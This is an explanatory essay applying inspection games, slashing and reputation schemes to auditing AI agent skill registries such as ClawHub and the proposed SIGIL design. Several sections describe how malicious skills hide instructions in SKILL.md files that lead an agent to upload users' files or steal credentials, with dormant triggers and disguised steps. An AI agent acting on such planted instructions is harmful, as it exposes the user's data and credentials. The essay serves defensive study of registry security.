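# Auditing Untrusted Software Developers: Game-Theoretic Models and the Incentives of Auditors

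## Who are the players, and why can an auditor not simply be trusted?

In software auditing, someone other than the author inspects code before other people run it. Game theorists study the case where there is little reason to trust the author. A developer submits code that may be benign or malicious. One or more auditors, human or software, inspect it and vote "safe" or "unsafe", and the vote determines whether users can install it. Game theorists work out what each party would gain from each of its choices, and so whether an auditor would choose to inspect carefully. Their models descend from inspection games, which were first studied in the 1960s for policing arms-control treaties and later applied to tax, accounting and customs (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013, *Inspection and crime prevention*).

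Public registries of "skills" for AI agents are a current and fairly well-measured case of the problem. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, reading files and calling other services. A skill extends an agent and is typically a folder with a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes a few scripts. The agent acts on those instructions with the privileges of the user who installed the skill. ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, held 68,096 listings on 14 July 2026, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). The number of listings had nearly doubled between March and June, and 77.86% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment. Early in the year, a developer needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, so, as *Towards Secure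 Agent Skills* (2026) points out, each attempt at an attack required little beyond the time to prepare it.

### How much of a registry is malicious?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most recent careful count in *From Instructions to Exploits*. They ran their own analysis tool on a snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills taken on 20 April 2026, then executed and read the 2,473 candidates it flagged. They confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the snapshot. If listings are a fair stand-in for submissions, this is an estimate of *m*, the probability that a given submission is malicious. The estimate is probably low, since nobody reviewed the skills the tool had passed. Two publishers account for 552 of the 627, and without them the share would fall to about 0.11%, so *m* seems to reflect the activity of a handful of attackers more than a fixed trait of developers in general. By 15 July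 the registry had removed everything from those two publishers, and only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in its records.

Other counts differ widely, mostly because of timing and method. The security company Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub (roughly 12%), and 824 among more than 10,700 (roughly 8%) by 16 February. Koi was counting in the middle of a campaign called ClawHavoc, to which *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes at least 1,184 skills from twelve accounts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, crawled two other registries in January and confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. They used a strict test, counting a skill only if it did something suspicious in a sandbox and two reviewers then judged it malicious.

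Scanner alarms are a much worse guide. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub's own scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% at the registry Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 still looked suspicious when compared with the surrounding software projects. This check may miss some malicious skills, because an attacker can write a project to match one, but 46.8% is still far above any rate that people have confirmed by hand.

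Even a good scanner can raise mostly false alarms when so few skills are malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on labelled samples, and the best of them missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones. If those rates held for the April snapshot, the detector would catch about 583 of the 627 malicious skills but also flag about 4,100 benign ones. Seven in eight alarms would be false, so someone would still have to read the code.

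### Why is code harder to judge than a calculation?

An auditor can check a calculation by repeating it, but often can't check a verdict on a skill that way, because the verdict depends on what the developer intended as well as on what the code does. Yang and colleagues therefore classify intent and harm separately. A skill is malicious if it was built to compromise its user, risky if its purpose is honest but its behaviour is dangerous, and suspicious, perhaps permanently, if it has unexplained hidden instructions. Under this scheme, they judged 95 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious to be so. The registries had already removed all 157. If two research teams with ample time can disagree on more than a third of the cases, a paid auditor with a queue of skills to review will do no better.

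Malicious skills are hard to detect because each part can look harmless on its own. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations that saves the finished file and then, in a step labelled mandatory, runs a backup script that uploads the presentation to a third party's server. Read alone, the instruction looks routine, and the script is just an upload tool of the kind many honest skills use. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of 703 malicious skills found in public repositories, describes the same disguise more generally, with credential theft presented as authentication setup and file collection as synchronisation.

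Programmers call code underhanded if it looks harmless to a human reader but is written to do harm. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) gathers examples, mostly from contests in which entrants compete to fool a reviewer. Many entries exploit mistakes that honest programmers often make, such as writing past the end of an array. In the language C, a double equals sign compares two values, while a single one overwrites the first with the second. In 2003 an attacker tried to slip a change into the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that depended on using one equals sign instead of two. An auditor who spots such a line may not be able to tell whether it is an attack or a mistake, and the developer can always apologise and fix it.

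An auditor can make the same excuse. One who took a bribe to approve the line can claim to have overlooked it, and so can one who never opened the file.

Wheeler thinks a few simple measures would significantly cut the risk from underhanded code. Candidates include editors that colour comments differently from live code and compilers that warn about suspect constructions. But skills are a harder case than the ones he examined. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in their malicious skills in the ordinary prose of SKILL.md files, which compilers don't check.

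The ground truth (whether a submission is in fact malicious) may also emerge long after the vote. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill with a 60-second limit. They later re-examined a sample of 413 skills that they had been unable to confirm, and 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired in that time. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a campaign of these skills had been running since July 2026. In *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, Loupia (2026) reports that a copy was still on Skills.sh at the end of November, with three favourable security scans beside it.

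Many schemes pay auditors according to the consensus verdict, the outcome of the auditors' own vote, because the ground truth is seldom known when payment is due. The consensus verdict can differ greatly from the truth. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners deployed on ClawHub and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three had covered. On a pool of 276 skills, of which human reviewers judged a sample, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills reviewers thought deserved a closer look (a looser standard than "malicious"). Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner nor a majority of them can serve as ground truth.

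### Honest, rational and malicious auditors

The models include three kinds of auditor. An honest auditor inspects every submission and reports what they find, whatever it pays. A rational auditor does whatever pays best. A malicious auditor wants a bad package admitted and will lose money to get it in. The malicious auditor is often the developer, voting through Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party secretly runs.

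Rational auditors get most of the attention because payments can push them toward or away from careful inspection. The same person may inspect carefully when it pays to do so, take a bribe when it is large enough, and otherwise become a lazy auditor, who votes "safe" without inspecting. No one can tell from a "safe" vote alone whether the auditor was careful, bribed or lazy. At the share of malicious skills in the April snapshot, a lazy auditor would be right about 99 times in 100.

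### A small game between a developer and an auditor

A payoff table shows what each player receives for every combination of choices. The one below is the smallest example in Kolokoltsov and colleagues, with the inspector renamed the auditor and the inspected individual renamed the developer. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and the auditor's second, in arbitrary units.

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
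|---|---|---|
| **Developer submits malicious code** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Developer submits benign code** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither player has a dominant strategy, which is a choice that is best whatever the other player does. The developer gains from writing malicious code if the auditor is idle but loses if the auditor inspects, and the auditor gains from inspecting only if there is malicious code to find.

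A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. No single cell of the table qualifies. If the auditor always inspects, the developer does better with benign code; but against benign code inspection is wasted effort, so the auditor stops; once the auditor stops, malicious code pays again, and the auditor has a reason to resume. (This circle, in a setting with many auditors, is the verifier's dilemma.)

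The game's only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the auditor inspects with probability *q*, malicious code earns the developer −*q* + 2(1 − *q*) on average and benign code earns 0. These are equal when *q* = 2/3. If the developer submits malicious code with probability *m*, inspecting earns the auditor *m* − (1 − *m*) on average and not inspecting earns −2*m*. These are equal when *m* = 1/4. At these probabilities, neither player can do better by switching.

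Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. If the penalty quadruples, so that a caught developer loses 4 instead of 1, the auditor's inspection rate drops from 2/3 to 1/3, but the malicious share stays at a quarter. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit the general point to Tsebelis, who applied such games to criminal justice and argued that heavier sentences change how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate.

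The result depends on who keeps the fine. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also solve a version in which the inspector pockets it. Write *g* for the developer's gain from an undetected attack, which is also the inspector's loss, *f* for the fine, *c* for the audit cost (what one real inspection costs the auditor), and *λ* for the chance that an inspection catches malicious code that is there. In equilibrium

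*m* = *c* / (*λ*(*g* + *f*)) and *q* = *g* / (*λ*(*g* + *f*)),

provided that inspecting a known violator is worth its cost, *λ*(*g* + *f*) > *c*, and that certain inspection would deter, *λf* > (1 − *λ*)*g*. Here a larger fine does reduce the malicious share, because it gives the inspector a reason to look. Halving the audit cost halves it. Underhanded code works on *λ*: the harder the malice is to see, the more of it there is in equilibrium, and the more often the inspector has to look.

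None of this is a forecast. A real registry has thousands of developers, most of whom would never submit malware at any price, and the quarter in the example comes from payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The mismatch on the auditor's side is more serious. The auditor in the table loses 2 when malicious code gets through, which suits someone guarding their own system. An outside auditor on a flat fee does the work of inspecting but suffers none of the harm. Leaving out the fee, their payoffs are −1 for inspecting and 0 for not inspecting, whatever the developer does, so not inspecting is a dominant strategy. The developer's best reply is malicious code, which earns 2 every time. These two choices form a Nash equilibrium with no randomness, in which users are always exposed to malicious code.

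### Putting the loss back

An outside auditor does not bear the loss from a bad audit, so audit schemes try to impose one. A stake is money that an auditor deposits and can lose. Slashing takes part of it, *S*, as the penalty for one vote judged wrong, and a reward, *R*, pays for one vote judged right. Reputation-weighted voting gives more say to auditors with a good record, so that a crowd of new accounts cannot simply outvote everyone else. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these in SIGIL, a design for a skill registry. Its threat model allows for individual malicious auditors but assumes that the reputation-weighted majority is honest. This is a form of the honest-majority assumption, the premise that auditors holding most of the voting weight vote truthfully whatever their incentives. SIGIL therefore assumes that most of the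 voting weight is already used truthfully, which is the behavior its penalties and rewards are meant to produce.

Whether such payments can work depends on three facts, the most tangible of which is the audit cost. Liu and colleagues processed 98,380 skills in about 72 hours on one large server, but two researchers then had to review 762 of them independently by hand. A rational auditor will be tempted to skip that manual review.

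The chance that malware is discovered matters as much as the size of the penalty, because an auditor can be penalized for approving malware only after someone discovers it. To an auditor who weighs average gains and losses, a one-in-ten chance of a slash of 20 is no worse than a certain slash of 2. An auditor who withdraws their stake before the discovery loses nothing.

An auditor's incentives also depend on how they think the other auditors will vote. Suppose the consensus verdict decides who earns *R* and who forfeits *S*. An auditor who finds the malicious line but believes everyone else will vote "safe" without reading it expects to lose money by reporting it.

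## When do rewards and penalties make honest voting the best choice?

Shen and colleagues specify the rewards and penalties of SIGIL, their skill registry, in enough detail to calculate the payoff of a vote. They model one round of auditing as a game and conclude that honest auditing is its only equilibrium. The payoffs support a somewhat weaker result, which holds only while most other auditors vote truthfully.

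### SIGIL's rules

A developer who wants to publish a skill pays a fee that funds the audit. At least five auditors must then claim the job, each adding a deposit to their standing stake. They inspect the skill using any method, manual or automated, and vote "safe", "unsafe" or "abstain".

Each vote is weighted by the auditor's reputation, a score from 0 to 1,000 that starts at 100 for new auditors. The registry approves the skill if the auditors voting "safe" hold at least 60% of the reputation of everyone who did not abstain. A larger stake does not give a vote more weight, because otherwise a rich attacker could buy the vote. The stake makes extra accounts expensive and provides money to slash.

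Auditors are paid as soon as the vote closes, based on the consensus verdict. The base reward for each skill is a flat amount plus an amount that rises with the skill's length. An auditor who agrees with the consensus earns a share of the base reward equal to their reputation divided by the reputation cap, so a newcomer earns a tenth of it. An auditor who disagrees loses twice the base reward, whatever their reputation.

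Here *r* is reputation as a fraction of the cap, and *g* is the slash as a multiple of the base reward. (In the inspection game above, *g* was the developer's gain from an attack.) If we count money in base rewards and ignore a small protocol fee, *R* = *r* and *S* = *g*, with *g* = 2 by default.

Reputation changes later, depending on how the skill behaves. Auditors who voted "safe" gain 15 points if the skill gets through a monitoring period without incident. If a challenger brings new evidence and a re-audit reverses the approval, they lose 30 points and pay the slash. The challenger receives 30% of the slashed money, the auditors who voted "unsafe" share 40%, and the registry's treasury keeps the rest. If the challenge fails, the challenger pays for the re-audit.

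When the consensus was wrong, the ground truth affects an auditor's pay only through this later slashing, which may not fully repay those who were right. Suppose five auditors of equal reputation approve malicious code by four votes to one. The dissenter loses 2 when the vote closes and receives 3.2 after the reversal, which is 40% of the 8 slashed from the others. If the vote is three to two, each dissenter loses 2 and gets back only 1.2. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and add a reputation bonus to help offset it.

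### The payoff table

In the game, one developer submits benign or malicious code, and one auditor either votes truthfully or votes "safe" regardless of the code. *U* is what the developer earns from an approved benign skill, *F* is the publication fee, and *B* is the bribe the developer pays for a "safe" vote on malicious code. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first.

| | Auditor votes truthfully | Auditor always votes "safe" |
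|---|---|---|
| **Developer submits benign code** | *U* − *F*, *R* | *U* − *F*, *R* |
| **Developer submits malicious code** | −*F*, *R* | −*F* − *B*, *B* − *S* |

On benign code, both of the auditor's strategies produce the same vote and the same reward. On malicious code, a truthful vote earns *R* and a "safe" vote earns *B* − *S*, so the truthful vote earns more whenever *B* < *R* + *S*. Under that condition, truthful voting weakly dominates, meaning it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

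Shen and colleagues give two different limits on the bribe, both stricter than needed to make truthful voting dominant. In the text, they assume that a rational briber pays less than *S*, but in the note under their table, they put the bribe below *R*. For a top-rated auditor, the limit is 2 base rewards in the text and 1 in the note, but truthful voting stays dominant for bribes up to 3. For a newcomer, the three limits are 2, 0.1 and 2.1. It is unclear why a rational briber would stop at *S*, since what an attacker can afford depends on what the attack would earn.

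In this game, a larger slash only raises the price of a bribe. Without a bribe, truthful voting would dominate even if *S* were zero, because a wrong vote would still forfeit the reward. The slash therefore doesn't have to exceed the base reward, which is one reason Shen and colleagues give for setting *g* at 2.

The developer earns *U* − *F* from benign code in either column and −*F* or less from malicious code, so benign code is better as long as *U* is positive. If the developer submits benign code and the auditor votes truthfully, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

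When the code is benign, an auditor who departs from this equilibrium by always voting "safe" still earns *R*, although Shen and colleagues write that any player who departs from it loses something. The developer facing that auditor still prefers benign code, so benign code and an auditor who never reads it are also in equilibrium.

If some developers attack whatever the incentives, so that a share *m* of submissions is always malicious, the equilibrium is unique. Truthful voting then earns an auditor *m*(*R* + *S* − *B*) more per vote than always voting "safe". This is positive for any *m* above zero if the bribe is below *R* + *S*, so the auditor strictly prefers to vote truthfully. The difference may be small, however. At the malicious share in ClawHub's April snapshot, and with no bribe, it is about 3% of the base reward for a top-rated auditor.

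### What the table leaves out

The table leaves out the cost of inspection, which an auditor needs to do to vote truthfully but can skip by automatically voting "safe". Even a small cost could exceed that 3%.

Shen and colleagues also assume in the table that the 19 other auditors vote truthfully, so the consensus verdict always matches the ground truth and one auditor's vote never changes it. Malicious code never gets in, and a developer who pays a bribe gets nothing for it. This is why the developer's payoffs include no proceeds from a successful attack. The developer prefers benign code because the other 19 would reject malicious code however the auditor in the table votes.

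A single vote can easily matter on a panel of five. If the auditors have equal reputations and the other four split two against two, the fifth auditor's vote decides the consensus verdict and earns *R* either way. Voting "safe" on malicious code earns *R* + *B*, so any bribe *B* makes the false vote more profitable than the honest one, unless the auditor fears a later reversal.

Unequal reputations make this worse. On a panel with four newcomers, a top-rated auditor holds 1,000 of the 1,400 points, or 71%, and decides every vote alone. Shen and colleagues require five auditors partly to prevent a single colluding auditor from approving malicious code, but their voting weights would let the top-rated auditor on this panel do so.

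Unless a majority of voters is assumed to be honest, voters can reach consensus on either answer. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Token Curated Registries*, analysed an earlier kind of registry, in which token holders vote on disputed entries and the losing side forfeits some of its tokens. They found that with more than two voters, unanimous acceptance and unanimous rejection could both be equilibria for the same entry, even though every voter knew how good it was.

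### How often must an auditor be right?

In the payoff table, an auditor who looks at the code always sees the truth. Real auditors make mistakes, and under SIGIL's rules a mistake costs more than a correct vote earns. Let *a* be the probability that an auditor's vote matches the consensus verdict. On average, a vote earns

*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *g*

base rewards. Setting this to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

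*a* = *g* / (*g* + *r*).

With *g* = 2, a top-rated auditor breaks even at an accuracy of 2/3, or about 67%. A newcomer with *r* = 0.1 needs 2/2.1, or about 95%. The table gives the break-even accuracy for other slashes and reputations, excluding audit costs.

| Slash, in base rewards | Newcomer (*r* = 0.1) | Halfway up (*r* = 0.5) | Top-rated (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 94% | 75% | 60% |
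| 2 | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 80% |

An auditor can also use the formula to decide whether to vote. SIGIL slashes votes that differ from the consensus and leaves abstentions out of the count, so abstaining presumably carries no penalty. If so, an auditor expects to gain from voting only when their confidence of matching the consensus is above *g*/(*g* + *r*). A newcomer should abstain when less than 95% sure of matching it, while a top-rated auditor can vote when 67% sure. The skills that are hardest to judge would then be left to the few auditors with high reputations.

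### The 600-round simulation

Shen and colleagues tested the rules by simulating 600 rounds with 20 auditors, 15 honest and 5 malicious. Five auditors, chosen at random, took part in each round. Every auditor started with 100 token credits (TC, the registry's currency) and a reputation of 100. A vote with the consensus earned 0.56 TC and 15 reputation points, while a vote against it lost 1.12 TC and 30 points. Reputation also decayed by 0.5% at a time so that auditors could not rely on past work.

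An auditor in this set-up sits on about 150 panels. The third column of the table gives the approximate final balance each auditor should have after that many panels, based on the pay rule alone.

| Type of auditor | Final balance (TC) | Balance predicted from the pay rule | Final reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 189.25 | 184 | 744.84 |
| Correct 80% of the time | 147.66 | 134 | 327.24 |
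| Malicious in half of its rounds | 34.59 | 58 | 11.69 |
| Malicious, correct 30% of the time | 0 | 8 | 5.96 |

The simulated balances are in the predicted order, though some differ greatly from the predicted amounts. Honest auditors gain and malicious ones lose, as the designers intended, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that malicious auditors vote against the consensus. The simulated attackers also keep voting maliciously as they go broke, which a rational auditor would not do.

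The simulation also pays every auditor as if they were top-rated. It tracks reputations, which start at 100, but pays the full 0.56 TC for every correct vote, while SIGIL's own rule would pay a newcomer 0.056 TC. This matters a great deal for the auditors who are correct 80% of the time. Under the formula, they need *r* = 0.5 to break even, but they finished with a reputation of only 327. They gain 6 points per vote on average, and decay cancels that gain at a reputation of about 300 if it applies every round, as the reported scores suggest.

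Under SIGIL's actual pay rule, these auditors would therefore lose money throughout. A rough calculation from the average path of their reputation puts their final balance near 82 TC, a loss of about 18 TC, whereas the simulation shows a gain of 48 TC. Auditors who are always correct would still profit, finishing near 146 TC. With this decay and workload, an auditor must be right about 84% of the time to break even in the long run.

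### How large should the slash be?

Shen and colleagues also tested slashes from 0.25 to 4 times the base reward, for auditors with accuracies from 55% to 100%. They judged 1.5 too lenient because an auditor with 65% accuracy could still profit. At 4, an auditor with 80% accuracy lost 64.71 TC of an initial 200, which they thought too harsh on someone useful but imperfect. They chose 2 and considered anything from 2 to 3 reasonable.

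These results are hard to fit to a single pay rule. An auditor with 65% accuracy profits at *g* = 1.5 only if *r* is above 0.81, but the reputation of someone who is wrong that often would drift toward zero. At *g* = 4, a top-rated auditor with 80% accuracy should break even, so a loss of 65 TC suggests pay well below the top rate. A larger slash certainly raises the accuracy that auditors need, but the sweep is weaker evidence that 2 is the right value.

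The break-even accuracy can be much lower. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose auditors vote on the individual steps of an AI system's reasoning. The network pays every auditor the same reward for agreeing with the consensus, but is more likely to slash auditors with poor reputations. If *p* is the probability that a wrong vote leads to a slash, the break-even accuracy is *pS*/(*R* + *pS*). This is the same rule as SIGIL's, except that reputation affects the penalty instead of the reward.

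In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, *R* is 6, *S* is 8 and *p* is at most 0.5, so even an auditor with the worst possible reputation breaks even by voting correctly 40% of the time. That auditor would make an average profit of 1 per vote by tossing a coin. The paper's proof that malicious auditors lose money covers only auditors who vote wrongly every time, not those who guess or who vote correctly until a valuable target comes along.

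A low bar protects honest voters who make mistakes. Huang and colleagues put the error rate of human experts at about 30%, and an expert with that error rate earns at least 3 per vote on average under the rules in *TRUST*. In SIGIL, the same expert would need a reputation above 857 to break even, but with the decay used in the simulation, their reputation would settle below the 100 they started with. SIGIL's penalties would therefore drive out many honest people along with the careless ones, while the penalties in *TRUST* would let people profit from guessing.

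### Recruiting new auditors

A newcomer to SIGIL earns a tenth of the base reward for a correct vote and loses twice the base reward for a wrong one, so a single mistake cancels the income from 20 correct votes. Only the best of the six scanning tools that Shen and colleagues tested, at 96.0% accuracy, would earn a newcomer more in rewards than it lost in penalties. Even a newcomer who is never wrong loses money if an inspection costs more than a tenth of the base reward, which seems likely for anyone who reads the code by hand.

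Starting pay is low because, if new accounts earned full pay and carried full weight, an attacker could open dozens of Sybil identities, or abandon an account with a bad record and start again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem more generally. In its model, strangers meet at random and each can gain by cheating the other. Everyone can see the past conduct attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

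If names were permanent, it would be enough to punish known cheats. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so established players have to treat all newcomers badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They proved that if players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain substantially more cooperation than this one. Letting players change names freely therefore makes some mistreatment of honest newcomers unavoidable.

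They also considered entry fees, which let newcomers be trusted at once but keep out people who expect to gain little from taking part. SIGIL uses both methods by requiring a minimum stake and paying newcomers less.

Under SIGIL, a good auditor loses little before breaking even. An auditor who is right 90% of the time needs a reputation of 222 to break even. At the simulation's rates of gain and decay, they would get there after about 17 votes, having lost less than one base reward in total. It could take much longer in practice, because reputation rises only after each skill's monitoring period ends. An auditor who is right 80% of the time needs a reputation of 500 and would, on average, never reach it. Over time, the scheme therefore selects mainly for accuracy, and an honest auditor who is right less than about 84% of the time should not join.

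Offering more money may not help. When fewer than five auditors claim a skill, SIGIL raises the base reward by 25% for each interval that passes. If the slash rises in proportion, the break-even accuracy does not change. If the slash stays fixed, doubling the reward after four intervals lowers the accuracy a newcomer needs to break even only from 95% to 91%. Cutting the slash or raising the starting reputation would lower it more, but a smaller slash makes bribes cheaper and a higher starting reputation gives Sybil identities more votes.

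The starting score also limits how much SIGIL can punish anyone through reputation. The malicious auditors in the simulation finished with scores of about 6 and 12, while a new account starts at 100. Any of them who could afford another minimum stake would do better to open a new account.

A high accuracy bar is also a poor test of whether an auditor has inspected the code. If the other auditors vote truthfully, a lazy auditor's 99% accuracy is enough to clear even the newcomer's bar, so the lazy auditor earns money from the first day. The best detector in Yang and colleagues' tests would be right only about 94% of the time because of its false alarms, so an auditor who joined SIGIL and faithfully reported the detector's results would lose money at first.

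## What happens when checking is costly and most code is benign?

SIGIL's payoff table treats inspection as free. Suppose instead that each real inspection costs the auditor *c*, and keep the table's other assumptions: an inspection always reveals the truth, and the other auditors vote truthfully. Leave bribes aside as well. An auditor who inspects then earns *R* − *c* on every submission. A lazy auditor earns *R* on benign code and loses *S* on malicious code, which averages (1 − *m*)*R* − *mS*. Inspecting is the better choice only if

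*m* > *c* / (*R* + *S*).

If the slash is twice the reward, as it is for a top-rated auditor in SIGIL, and 1% of the code is malicious, auditing is worthwhile for the auditor only if it costs less than 3% of the reward. For a $50 reward, that is $1.50, or a minute and a half of work at $60 an hour.

A registry could raise the slash instead. If an inspection costs half the reward, the slash has to exceed 49 times the reward when 1% of code is malicious. It has to exceed 450 times the reward when the share is 0.11%, as in ClawHub's April snapshot with its two most prolific attackers excluded. Penalties that large also punish honest mistakes severely. With a slash of 49 times the reward, an auditor must be right 98% of the time to break even, before counting inspection costs.

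Inspection errors also change the threshold. An auditor who approves everything without inspecting it is right with probability 1 − *m*, so an inspection that is right with probability *a* is worthwhile only if *a* − (1 − *m*) exceeds *c*/(*R* + *S*). When 1% of code is malicious, an inspection that is right 99% of the time gains the auditor nothing over blind approval, even if it is free. The best detector in Yang and colleagues' tests, at about 94%, would earn the auditor less than blind approval.

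A detector is more useful for choosing what to read. At a malicious share of 1%, the same detector would flag about 7% of submissions, including 93% of the malicious ones. Suppose an auditor runs it at no cost, reads only the flagged code and approves the rest. If reading always reveals whether code is malicious, the auditor can spend up to 39% of the reward per skill on each skill read and still do better than approving everything unread. The limit is 3% for an auditor who reads everything. But the auditor approves any malicious code the detector misses, and a developer with access to the same detector can keep revising malicious code until it passes.

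### Why honesty on both sides is not an equilibrium

Suppose auditing works so well that every developer submits benign code. Then *m* is zero, and no reward or slash, however large, gives a rational auditor a reason to pay for an inspection. Once auditors stop inspecting, submitting malicious code becomes profitable again. This problem, called the verifier's dilemma, rules out the outcome SIGIL was designed to reach, in which developers submit benign code and auditors inspect it.

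Better payment rules of the same kind would not help. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, prove an impossibility theorem with three premises:

- An auditor's report has only two possible values, such as "safe" and "unsafe".
- An inspection of honest work always comes out "safe".
- Inspecting has a cost above zero.

Under these assumptions, no payment scheme has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) where the developer and the auditors are all honest.

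To prove this, suppose such an equilibrium exists and consider any one auditor. The developer is honest, so the auditor's inspection finds the code safe, and the auditor reports "safe". If the auditor skipped the inspection and still reported "safe", the report and therefore the payment would be the same, but the auditor would save the inspection cost *c*. The auditor gains by switching, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

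This argument holds for any size of *R* or *S* and any number of auditors, whether or not the scheme compares their votes. It assumes that the scheme has access only to the auditors' reports. It would not apply to a scheme that could monitor the auditors' work, or to one that gave them something to find in honest submissions, as planted flaws do.

Code auditing already violates the second premise, because benign code often sets off alarms. But false alarms alone don't give auditors a reason to audit honestly. If every submission is benign and auditors are paid for votes that match the ground truth, a false alarm can only turn a correct vote into a wrong one, so a rational auditor has even less reason to check the code.

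The theorem leaves two possibilities open. Some developers may attack whatever the incentives, in which case *m* stays above zero and whether auditors inspect depends on the threshold *c*/(*R* + *S*). Otherwise the players can reach a mixed equilibrium, with some cheating and some checking. Zhao, Chen and Zhou point to opML, a protocol for checking the outputs of AI models, as a scheme that achieves only a mixed equilibrium.

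Skipping checks can save a lot of money even when software does the checking. In *How Much Verifier's Dilemma and Staking Pools Adversely Affect Decentralization of Ethereum*, Homoliak, Hruby and colleagues (2026) studied Ethereum, a public blockchain whose validators are supposed to check transactions before vouching for them. The protocol cannot detect whether they did. Running a node that checks costs about 20% of a validator's rewards, and running one that doesn't costs about 4%. In their simulations, validators that skipped the checks consistently earned more than honest ones. If a skill auditor could save the same 16% of the reward by not inspecting, and faced a slash of twice the reward, they would inspect only if more than about 5% of submissions were malicious.

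Sharing the cost of one check among many validators may not solve the problem. When Homoliak and colleagues let validators join a pool, the population quickly became a single pool that used a form of the lazy strategy.

### How much cheating does a mixed equilibrium leave?

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, calculate what happens in this case for optimistic rollups. A rollup processes transactions away from a blockchain's main ledger to save computation there, then posts a claim about the result. The claim stands unless someone challenges it within a waiting period. One auditor who finds a false claim can prove it false, so no vote is needed. The party that posts the claim corresponds to the developer, and a false claim corresponds to malicious code.

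Let *D* be the deposit that a developer forfeits to the auditor when caught, *L* the auditor's loss if a false claim gets through, and *G* the developer's gain from it. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer cheats** | −*D*, *D* − *c* | *G*, −*L* |
| **Developer is honest** | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |

As long as *c* is less than *D* + *L*, the two players chase each other around the table as they did in the first small game, so the only equilibrium is mixed. If the developer cheats with probability *m*, inspecting earns the auditor *mD* − *c* on average and not inspecting earns −*mL*. These are equal when

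*m* = *c* / (*D* + *L*).

If the auditor inspects with probability *q*, cheating earns the developer −*qD* + (1 − *q*)*G* and honesty earns 0. These are equal when

*q* = *G* / (*D* + *G*).

Cheating goes undetected when the developer cheats and the auditor happens not to look, which has probability

*m*(1 − *q*) = *c* / (*D* + *L*) × *D* / (*D* + *G*).

These are the earlier formulas for an inspector who keeps the fine, except that inspections can now be imperfect and the auditor's loss no longer has to equal the developer's gain.

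Mamageishvili and Felten consider an example in which a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, the auditor's stake is $100,000, and a successful cheat could steal $1 billion. The developer cheats on about nine in ten million claims and the auditor inspects 99.9% of the time, so about one claim in a billion involves undetected cheating. Theft averages about 91 cents per claim, slightly less than the cost of one check. They expect real systems to be more secure than this because some validators are altruistic or care about their reputation.

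In equilibrium, the auditor's average payoff is −*mL*, a loss of about nine cents per claim, so a rational auditor would not sign up. A flat fee could cover the loss without changing either probability, since the auditor would receive it in every cell of the table.

The one-in-a-billion figure also depends heavily on a $1 check backed by a $1 million deposit. If a skill registry's inspections cost $50, the deposit and the auditor's stake were $500 each, and an attack were worth $5,000, the same formulas would give a different result: 5% of submissions would be malicious, auditors would inspect 91% of submissions, and about one submission in 220 would contain undetected malicious code.

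A larger deposit makes cheating rarer, but it also makes checking rarer. The effects can cancel out, as they do when the deposit in the rollup example grows a hundredfold:

| Deposit | Cheating, per billion claims | Inspection rate | Undetected cheating, per billion claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 909 | 99.9% | 0.91 |
| $10 million | 99 | 99.0% | 0.98 |
| $100 million | 10 | 90.9% | 0.91 |

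Undetected cheating is most likely when *D* equals the square root of *G* × *L*, here $10 million. Below that point, a larger deposit still helps somewhat by reducing attempts, because even a false claim that an auditor catches delays everyone's transactions. With no deposit, attempts are free, and only constant inspection keeps false claims out. A registry where anyone with a week-old account can publish is in a similar position.

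### Do more auditors help?

Adding auditors makes things slightly worse in this model. Suppose *n* auditors decide independently whether to check, and those who catch a false claim split the deposit. The developer is indifferent between cheating and being honest when the chance that nobody checks equals *D*/(*D* + *G*), whatever *n* is. With more auditors, each therefore checks less often, and the chance that at least one checks stays at 99.9%. But they have to share the reward, so cheating must become more common before checking is worth its cost.

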